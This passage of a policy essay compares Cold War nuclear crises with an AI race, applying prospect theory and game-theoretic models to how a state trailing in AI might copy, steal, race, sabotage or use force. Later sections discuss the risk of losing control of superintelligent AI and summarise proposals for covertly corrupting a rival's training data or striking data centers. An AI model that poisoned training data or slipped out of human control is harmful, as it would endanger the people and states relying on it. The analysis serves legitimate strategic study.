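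On 27 October, Malin recorded Khrushchev as saying that he didn't think the Americans would dare to attack now. Believing war was less likely, Khrushchev publicly demanded that day that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. A Soviet battery in Cuba then shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow, killing the pilot. Castro, who expected an invasion within days, urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. War now seemed close, and Khrushchev quickly settled, accepting Kennedy's terms on 28 October.

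Kennedy also became more cautious as the danger rose. His advisers had agreed to attack any battery that shot down an American plane, but he held off when one did. Most of them opposed trading away the missiles in Turkey, but Kennedy said most people would think the trade was fair. That evening he sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would go within a few months if Moscow kept the deal secret. His public concession was a promise not to invade Cuba. Meanwhile, the armed forces kept preparing an attack that could have begun within days, so Kennedy was still running a risk, though a smaller one.

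Keeping the trade secret made Kennedy look firmer than he had been. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) describes how Stevenson, Kennedy's ambassador to the United Nations, suffered for proposing the kind of trade that Kennedy then made. Later officials who believed that toughness alone had worked were drawing lessons from an inaccurate account of the crisis.

### What neither leader knew

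Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Nearly 100 of them were tactical weapons, meant for use against an invading force. Sorensen recalled, according to Time, that the Joint Chiefs had assured Kennedy there were no warheads on the island. The advisers who discussed an invasion therefore badly underestimated its danger.

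The surviving orders suggest that Soviet commanders did not have authority to fire their nuclear missiles if the United States attacked, although *Time* also states that they did. On 22 October, Moscow told its commander in Cuba to resist a landing without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it repeated that he needed its permission to use them. But Moscow could not physically lock the weapons, and officers on the island had just shot down a plane without its approval.

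Khrushchev did not fully control his submarines either. Four had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships found one, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He recalled that when B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries, planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not understand what was happening.

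Other submariners said that Savitsky thought war had begun and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. In one version, a signaling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

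None of the men who described the order witnessed the exchange between Savitsky and Arkhipov. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline and did not describe his own part. He resented the publicity and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence is not strong evidence against the story. It seems reasonably certain that a frightened captain came close to an irreversible mistake. Whether one nuclear torpedo at sea would have led to a general nuclear war is a separate question. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried one, so Kennedy had no reason to include this danger in any estimate he made.

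### Berlin in 1961

Khrushchev did put a number on the risk of war in the earlier crisis over West Berlin, which lay inside communist East Germany. He was threatening to sign a peace treaty that would give East Germany control over Western access to the city. On 8 July 1961 he told the Yugoslav foreign minister, Koča Popović, that the chance of war was 5 percent. He thought it would have been 1 percent if the former US secretary of state John Foster Dulles had still been alive, because Dulles had known where to stop. Later in the meeting he lowered the figure to "even less" than 5 percent (Soviet *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and K. Popovic*, 1961). When Popović observed that a risk of 3 or 5 percent remained, Khrushchev agreed but said he would still sign.

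He argued that waiting another three years would make things worse because West Germany was getting stronger and might acquire nuclear weapons. He also thought America's allies would restrain it, since they would be the first to die.

Khrushchev's estimate might have been an attempt to reassure a worried visitor. If he meant it, he regarded a risk of several percent as real but acceptable. The US embassy in Moscow was much gloomier, warning in its *Telegram From the Embassy* that if the West refused any compromise, the chances of "war or ignominious Western retreat" would be close to 50-50. But that figure includes retreat as well as war, so it cannot be compared directly with Khrushchev's.

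In July, Kennedy attended a briefing on a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. He asked how long Americans would have to stay in shelters, and according to The American Prospect (1994), the answer was about two weeks. He told everyone present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. On 25 July he announced a military buildup. In August, Khrushchev told other communist leaders that the West had proved less firm than he had expected, but he then acted relatively cautiously. East Germany closed the border on 13 August and built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving but did not block Western access. Khrushchev then dropped his deadline for the treaty. In late October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for about 16 hours before both sides withdrew.

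### The 1973 alert

In the crisis of October 1973, by contrast, the United States deliberately raised the nuclear danger and the Soviet Union ignored it. Israel had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned President Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Late on 24 October, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a few other officials put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert. They apparently did not wake Nixon, who was in the middle of the Watergate scandal.

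Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's meetings, wrote in a 1995 memoir that the alert puzzled the leaders. He recalled that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wanted to mobilize in response, while others saw no sense in fighting the United States over Egypt and Syria. Brezhnev decided not to respond. Kissinger also pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army, which removed much of the reason for Soviet intervention.

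In their accounts, the participants focus on what the other side wanted rather than on the odds of nuclear war. Both governments seem to have thought those odds were very low. It is hard to say whether the alert achieved anything. If Israelyan was right that Soviet leaders never intended to send troops, there was no deployment to deter. The alert could also have been more dangerous than Kissinger supposed, since its safety depended on Brezhnev rejecting Andropov's advice.

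### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Relations were already tense. Two months earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later claimed that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

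Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses Eastern European archives and interviews with Soviet officials to argue that there was no war scare. He traces most accounts of a near war to Gordievsky, often through writers who cite one another. RYaN, the Soviet project that supposedly raised the alarm, was still under development, and officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons.

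Miles also cites a false alarm on 26 September, when Soviet satellites appeared to detect American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles thinks commanders who expected an attack would have questioned Petrov's judgment.

The opposing case comes mostly from American intelligence. Leonard Perroots, who was responsible for US Air Force intelligence in Europe, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the American alert in response. A presidential advisory board investigated after he complained and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2025) also cites a complaint in a Soviet General Staff article from early 1984 that NATO's exercises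 had become hard to tell from preparations for war. In 2021 the State Department published Perroots's memorandum in an official history, and Miles restated his own case a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. The department has since removed the memorandum and related records from that history, as *The Washington Post* reported in November 2025.

Much of this evidence is compatible because it concerns different people. Miles argues convincingly that the top Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and never considered striking first. He is less convincing about the forces in the field, where he accepts that some units raised their alert but denies that they feared a surprise attack. If Perroots's intelligence was accurate, the danger was how the Americans might have responded. According to the board's report, which Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) introduce in *The 1983 War Scare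 Declassified and For Real*, Perroots acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

According to Miles, Soviet leaders never weighed a small chance of war during the exercise, because they didn't think war was possible then. President Reagan did reconsider, writing in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them the United States had no such intention.

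### Caution, luck and deliberate risk

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. The American Scholar contrasts two recent books on it. The lawyer Theodore Voorhees thinks there was never much danger of nuclear war, while the historian Serhii Plokhy sees a near disaster. Voorhees's view fits the last days of the crisis well, because each leader then gave up something important to avoid fighting.

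On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara told his colleagues that the Soviet missiles in Cuba hardly changed the military balance. Kennedy could have privately offered to trade them for the American missiles in Turkey, but he chose a public confrontation. He was worried about Berlin, his credibility and his own political position. Robert Kennedy recalled telling him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and the president agreed. Kennedy and Khrushchev both ran a real risk of nuclear war for political ends, then tried to reduce it once they were frightened.

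Kennedy and Khrushchev could reduce only some of the risk of nuclear war. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who had advised bombing the missiles, later attributed Kennedy's success to plain dumb luck. In a report for the United States Institute of Peace (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs argues that the danger came more from events the two leaders did not control than from what they wanted. The episode on B-59 supports him, since Arkhipov could have been on any of the four submarines and happened to be on that one. But the leaders' caution also made them less dependent on luck, because settling within a week of Kennedy's speech left less time for accidents.

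### Why survival proves little

The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the risk was small. The table shows how often the world would get through a series of crises without one if every crisis carried the same independent risk.

| Risk of nuclear war in each crisis | Chance of surviving 4 crises | Chance of surviving 20 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% |
| 15% | 52% | 4% |
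| 33% | 20% | 0.03% |

The world survived the four episodes described here, but that would be likely whether the risk in each was 1 percent or 5 percent. Kroenig lists 20 crises between nuclear powers, and the fact that none led to nuclear war almost rules out an average risk of one in three. But crises differ in risk. If the Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three risk of nuclear war and the other 19 carried 1 percent each, there would still have been a 55 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 20. The absence of nuclear war therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy.

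A selection effect also makes it harder to judge how dangerous these crises were from their outcomes. If nuclear war would have killed everyone, anybody who studied the crises would find that humanity had survived them, however dangerous they were. A war in 1962 would probably have left many survivors, so its absence is some evidence against a high risk of war. That evidence would be weaker if the survivors would have been few or too desperate to write history.

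There are more near misses to study, but the list of them is unreliable. The submarine commanders hid what happened on B-59 for decades, and other incidents may still be secret. Able Archer may owe much of its reputation as a near miss to repetition. Even with a complete list, we could not calculate the risk without knowing how often the last safeguard fails, and it held in every case on the list.

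## What would count as a loss for a state that trails in AI?

Kennedy and Khrushchev disputed missiles in Cuba and the status of Berlin, so it was fairly clear what each could lose. It is less clear what a trailing AI power, a state that knows it is behind a rival in advanced AI, loses by being behind, because its own AI may be improving every year. Prospect theory predicts that its government will be more willing to gamble if it compares an agreement with something better than the agreement offers. To apply the theory, we need to know how far behind the state is and what its leaders compare that position with.

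### Who is behind, and by how much?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of AI capability has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. Its figures, which run to December 2025, show Chinese models trailing by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Estimates from 2026 differ more. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. So CAISI's figure is probably the better estimate, even though it comes from one of the two rivals.

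In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3 percent on a test called LiveBench, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for the Chinese model and 83.4 for the American one. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, based mostly on tests with private questions or answers. The best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese one 46. By late November the scores were 65 and 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article predicted that tighter rules on renting chips and new defenses against copying would widen the gap to as much as nine months.

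These reports conflict less than they seem to, because when the leading models all score about the same on a test, a small difference in scores can hide a delay of many months. China is probably six to nine months behind in general capability, and the lag looks similar in hacking, which matters more directly for security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best Chinese model where the frontier was six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

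The gap in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. According to the same estimate, Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of rivals' models. ChinaTalk would add two months to the measured US lead because American companies often wait longer to release their best models.

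It is harder to say who is ahead in adoption. Senior security officials and experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, by OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), often called adoption the decisive factor. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download, and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) thinks the United States is behind in this area. It reports that businesses across the American economy already use the Chinese models, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

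Most other states trail the United States and China, although comparable figures are scarce. In May 2025, the French company Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on Epoch's index. A month earlier, Alibaba's Qwen3 had scored 139.4 and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8. Britain is harder to classify because some of the world's best models come from Google DeepMind, an American-owned company based in London. Epoch lists these models under both Britain and the United States.

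"Behind" can also mean several things. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, distinguishes five contests: building the most advanced AI, using it across the economy, using it for military power, supplying it to the rest of the world, and avoiding a disaster. He argues that a country could lose the first and still end up ahead overall if it handled accidents and disruption better. A government that believed this would have less reason to treat a seven-month lag as a loss.

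### What might a government compare itself with?

If a government compares an agreement with its present position, almost any agreement that lets its AI keep improving is a gain. Some Chinese policy fits this kind of comparison. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, a target China could meet however far ahead American models were. But Xi Jinping implied a comparison with other countries in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and should face up to the gap.

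The obvious reference point is parity with the leader. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This was an improvement on the year before, but measuring progress by the distance to the United States also reminds readers that China is still behind. European leaders use similar language. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs".

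A government may instead judge itself by a target it has announced. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to make his country one of the top three AI powers. It could reach that target and still be far behind the other two. In 2025, Britain's government accepted a goal of expanding its public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Meeting that goal does not depend on how any rival performs.

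China's best-known target is more ambiguous. The State Council's 2017 plan says that by 2030 China should be the world's *zhuyao* center of AI innovation. Translators often write "primary", but the word can also mean "major". China would have to overtake the United States within four years to become the primary center, but it is arguably a major one already. The introduction to a translated American report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), already calls China one of the world's leaders in AI. Chinese officials could therefore declare the target met without rewording it.

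Leaders might also want to recover a past status. In 2014, Xi told China's scientific academies that he had long wondered why Chinese science began to fall behind around the end of the Ming dynasty, in the seventeenth century. The Communist Party describes its main aim as national rejuvenation. A loss that old could make any inferior position look unacceptable, but we cannot use it to predict when a government will gamble. The same is true of the Soviet collapse in explanations of Putin's wars.

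Finally, a government might measure losses against the share it thinks a fair settlement would give it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. By this standard, an agreement that made China richer and safer could still count as a loss if it permanently reserved the best systems for the United States. However, "equal rights" might mean equal capability or only equal permission to try, and the first would set a much higher reference point.

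Chinese statements alone can thus support all five reference points. Officials also choose their words for an audience. A ministry asking for money has reason to emphasize the gap, and a negotiator has reason to claim that his country is owed more. These statements show which comparisons Chinese leaders could draw on, but they are weak evidence of which one those leaders use in private.

### The leader can feel it is losing too

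American officials have described even a reduced lead as a danger. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". President Trump's 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, put the lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

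A government that wants a lead "as large as possible" has no point at which it can feel secure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the anxiety is mainly psychological, because Americans kept saying that China was catching up while most measurements showed it still months behind.

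Suppose American leaders regard a lead of 12 months as normal and Chinese leaders regard parity as normal. If the United States is actually seven months ahead, the Americans are five months short of what they consider normal and the Chinese are seven months short. Both governments can see themselves as losing, even though the United States is ahead.

### One offer, two answers

On a hypothetical index of AI power, the trailing state stands at 100 and its rival at 200. A settlement would raise the trailing state to 120 for certain. If it refuses, it has a 40 percent chance of reaching 200 and a 60 percent chance of falling to 60. This gamble averages 116, so a risk-neutral government would settle.

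The table applies prospect theory's 1992 value function, which weights losses heavily. The numbers can be compared only within a row. The "weighted odds" columns also use the theory's decision weights.

| Reference point | Value of the settlement | Value of the gamble, true odds | Value of the gamble, weighted odds | Smallest settlement it would accept, weighted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (present position) | 14.0 | −11.7 | −8.7 | 95 |
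| 150 (halfway to the rival) | −44.9 | −58.3 | −49.6 | 116 |
| 200 (parity) | −106.4 | −104.5 | −90.2 | 134 |

A government that measures from 100 sees the settlement as a gain of 20 and the gamble as a serious risk of losing 40, so it readily settles. A government that measures from 200 sees the settlement as a certain loss of 80 and the gamble as a chance to avoid any loss. With the true odds, it prefers the gamble only slightly and would accept a settlement of 122 instead.

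Weighting the odds makes the preference much stronger. The 60 percent chance of the bad outcome counts as only about 52 percent, so the same government would need a settlement of 134. Weighting makes the gamble slightly more attractive to the government that starts from 100 but doesn't change its decision.

A government with an ambitious reference point may still choose not to gamble. If its reference point is 150, a settlement of 120 feels like a loss, but the government accepts it because a failed gamble would leave it 90 short instead of 30. It refuses the settlement only when its reference point is above about 160 with weighted odds, or about 190 with true odds.

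The reference point also matters only if the two options are fairly close in value. With weighted odds, governments with reference points of 100 and 200 disagree about settlements between 95 and 134. Both would reject an offer of 90 and accept one of 140. A negotiator who could raise the offer from 120 to 140 would not need to know the other side's reference point.

The trailing state's view of the offer may depend on what happens to its rival. Suppose the settlement still gives the trailing state 120 but also limits the rival to 150. If the trailing state's leaders want parity, and accept that parity now means 150, they move from the bottom row of the table to the middle one and settle, even though the terms for their own country are no better than before.

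None of these numbers should guide a real negotiation, because O'Neill's objection about scales applies to them. A gap of 3 percent, 12 points or seven months can describe roughly the same two countries, and there is no agreed way to convert any of these into power. If the step from 100 to 120 were worth more than its size on the index, the government that wanted parity might settle after all.

### What could move a reference point?

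There seems to be no direct research on how governments form or change their reference points in AI, so what follows is conjecture based on experiments with individuals and on older disputes between states.

A trailing state's own progress might make it more content, but perhaps not for long. Levy argued that states adjust to gains faster than to losses. If so, a government whose AI improves every year will soon see that improvement as normal, and a slower year may then feel like a setback. The government might also get used to the gap. Chinese leaders who were used to a seven-month lag would see a nine-month lag as a loss, even if their models were much better than the year before.

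Leaders' beliefs about the gap should matter more than the gap itself. Karl Mueller makes a related argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government that believed its companies were two months behind, and then learned they were eight months behind, might react as if it had lost six months.

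A public target with a date could fix a reference point that would otherwise drift. Officials who promised to lead the world by 2030 would be embarrassed to sign an agreement in 2029 that made this impossible. A vague target leaves more room to compromise, because the government can choose a looser reading of its own plan, as the two meanings of *zhuyao* would allow. But rivals at home can insist on the stricter reading.

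Export controls probably create a sharper sense of loss than a shortage that was always there. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Chinese companies lost access to chips they had been buying, on a known date and because of a foreign government's decision. The controls resemble the oil embargo on Japan in this respect, though they have done far less damage. Over time, the sense of loss could give way to a sense of gain if Chinese leaders stop expecting American chips and judge themselves by how quickly domestic ones improve.

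Whether China's government has adjusted to life without the chips or still feels the loss matters to a negotiator. Suppose the controls lower China's score on the index by 20 points. Under the 1992 value function, lifting them is worth 14 to a government that has adjusted and 31 to one that still feels the loss. A negotiator could therefore get more in return for the same concession from a government that had never accepted the controls, although that government might also be angrier.

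The wording of an agreement could also matter. Negotiators could describe the settlement in the example as 20 points more than the trailing state has now, or as 80 points less than its rival has. In the disease experiment, a similar change in wording reversed which option most people chose. But a government would hear both descriptions, and the leading state has its own public to persuade. If the American president tells voters that an agreement locks in their country's lead, Chinese leaders will hear it too, whatever the text says about equal rights.

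## What would a trailing AI power be likely to do?

A trailing AI power can copy the leading state's work, cut back on safety to catch up faster, resort to theft, sabotage, threats or force, or accept limits in return for a share of the benefits. The explanations that political scientists developed for risky choices in war often lead to different predictions about these options. In the table, "he" is the head of the trailing state's government.

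| Option | Preventive logic | Loss framing | Leader's insecurity | Brinkmanship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Sensible if the gap stays small | Less tempting to leaders who expect parity | Too slow if he needs a quick success | No clear prediction |
| Race with less safety | Tempting if coming second would be permanent | Tempting to leaders who expect parity, though fear of disaster may stop them | Tempting if only winning would save him | Useful if the danger frightens the rival into slowing down |
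| Steal | Tempting, because it narrows the gap | Tempting if it restores parity | Tempting unless exposure would disgrace him | Little use, because a secret puts no pressure on anyone |
| Sabotage | Tempting before the lead becomes decisive | Tempting as a way to avoid a certain loss | Tempting, though he cannot boast of a secret success | Useful only if the rival knows it could happen again |
| Threaten or use force | Tempting only if it would stop the rival's project | Tempting if peace means a large, certain loss | Tempting if he will fall anyway | Favors the state with more at stake |
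| Accept limits and a share | Unwise if the leading state could break the deal later | Acceptable to leaders who compare it with the present | Acceptable if he can survive it politically | Likely for the state with less resolve |

Copying is the obvious choice for a state that is a few months behind and expects the gap to stay about the same. The riskier options make sense mainly to a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage. Most writers on this subject have in mind an advantage from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would bring such an advantage.

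### Copying and stealing

Chinese laboratories already make up several months of their lag by training models on the outputs of American models. Such copying might be enough if AI adds to military power gradually. In that case, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, other states can keep rough parity through their own projects, so being first brings no decisive advantage.

Copying would work less well if AI began to speed up its own development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine thousands of automated researchers making progress ten times faster than today. A state seven months behind would then trail by as much progress as now takes almost six years, which would give its government much more reason to panic.

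Theft can reveal things that a model's outputs do not, and it may be easy. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a thief also learns how close the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because it encourages competitors to skimp on safety.

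### When does it pay to race?

Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause slows a state down without taking it out of the contest, and the AI it eventually builds is safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. State i's expected payoff against state j is

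P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

where s is the winner's chance of keeping control, 1 after a pause and 0.85 after a race.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), and the leading state would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both paused. If only the trailing state races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. Its chance of a safe win rises by 20 percentage points, but it also accepts a 5.7 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing is therefore the better choice unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

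The table shows how high C must be before each state prefers to pause, using the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty.

| Leading state's chance of winning if both pause | Leading state, if its rival pauses | Leading state, if its rival races | Trailing state, if its rival pauses | Trailing state, if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (parity) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
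| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the last row, both states race if C is below 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leading state pauses and the trailing state tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". But at parity, when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

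It therefore takes a greater fear of catastrophe to make a state hold back when it is far behind than when it is level with its rival. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the level of fear needed, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins. If the uncertainty doubles, the trailing state's threshold in the example falls from 3.6 to 1.6.

The model assumes that governments are risk-neutral. Other kinds of decision-maker would have very different thresholds in the same situation.

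| Head of the trailing state's government | Races against a pausing rival unless C exceeds |
|---|---|
| Is risk-neutral | 3.6 |
| Will lose office if his country loses the race, which is as bad for him as winning is good | 8.1 |
| Follows prospect theory and has accepted losing the race | 0.4 |
| Follows prospect theory and counts anything short of winning as a loss | 1.8 |

Loss framing makes racing more attractive, as expected. But with prospect theory's 1992 parameters, even a leader who feels he is losing is more cautious than a risk-neutral leader, because he weights the 5.7 percent chance of catastrophe at about twice its actual probability. In this example, fear for his job is a stronger reason to race than loss framing. As with nuclear war, the parameters may not apply to such an extreme outcome.

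A leader might also reject the model's 15 percent chance of losing control, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts who disagree widely. Their model also treats each state as one person, lets it choose only once, and ends the race when somebody wins.

### Does the size of the catastrophe matter?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. In his model, two states are ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can do mentally. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the AI stays under control and produces a prize V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. Their payoffs are

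First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Suppose the prize is 3, deployment costs 1, the chance of control is 80 percent, D is 10 and the second state gets nothing. Deploying first is worth −0.6 and coming second is worth −2. A state therefore deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Raising D to 100 lowers both payoffs by 18, so the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* has a similar result for companies, which race in a large enough market even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

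Tan's result depends on his assumption that if a state holds back, its rival will deploy equally dangerous AI anyway. If the rival instead used the extra time for testing and raised the chance of control to 95 percent, coming second would be worth −0.5 and waiting would be the better choice. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control would exceed the benefit of being first. Tan argues that their model describes states deciding whether to begin a race, whereas his describes a race already under way.

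The size of the catastrophe also matters if one state is less careful than the other. Suppose a trailing state has cut corners, so its chance of keeping control is 70 percent, while its rival's is 80 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, it still deploys first if D is 10, but waits if D is 20. To wait, it would have to recognize that it was the less careful one. Tan argues that a state that trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's will race harder as the danger grows. He thinks the heads of several American AI companies already reason this way.

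### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop each other from reaching superintelligence. They argue that a state's survival is in danger whether its rival loses control of a superintelligent AI or keeps control of it, so no great power would simply wait. A government could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training data. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply of data centers, or bomb the data centers themselves. Since each state knows that others can do this, none dares to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

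Sabotage appeals to a cautious state in decline because it might prevent a dangerous shift in power without the gamble of a war. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, is a precedent. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument assumes that rivals can find the important projects, damage them badly enough and avoid a wider war, and that the leading state expects sabotage. They want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that resemble ordinary technical faults. A state that blames a failed training run on a software bug will probably just start again.

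A trailing state is also likely to be behind in hacking, so its rival may be better at both defense and retaliation. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that large AI projects could use many AIs to find and fix their own security flaws. If covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

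### Would it threaten or use force?

Katzke and Futerman think a trailing state could rationally attack if a superintelligent AI would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. It would have to strike data centers or chip factories before the project was complete, and might hope to keep the fighting limited. In their view, the leading state can avoid this danger only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves.

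A trailing state could use this danger without attacking, through brinkmanship. The risk it would accept depends on how bad it thinks second place would be. Suppose a government values stopping its rival's project at 0 and nuclear war at −10. If it values living with the rival's lead at −0.1, it would run at most a 1 percent risk of nuclear war to stop the project. If it values living with that lead at −5, it would run up to a 50 percent risk.

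Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that before attacking the United States, a government would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the other country's independence. If each of these has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. Even an attack that was certain to stop the project would then make sense only if retaliation would do less than an eighth as much harm as losing independence.

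Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that preventive war is likely. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the program. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think the danger would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also raise the chance of war in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

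### How far does the comparison with war hold?

Japanese planners in 1941 could count American ships and their own barrels of oil. A lead in AI is harder to measure, so it is harder for a government to be sure that it must act now. Rendall and colleagues reply that uncertainty is also dangerous, because two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win a war, and one may not know that its rival has already broken into its computers.

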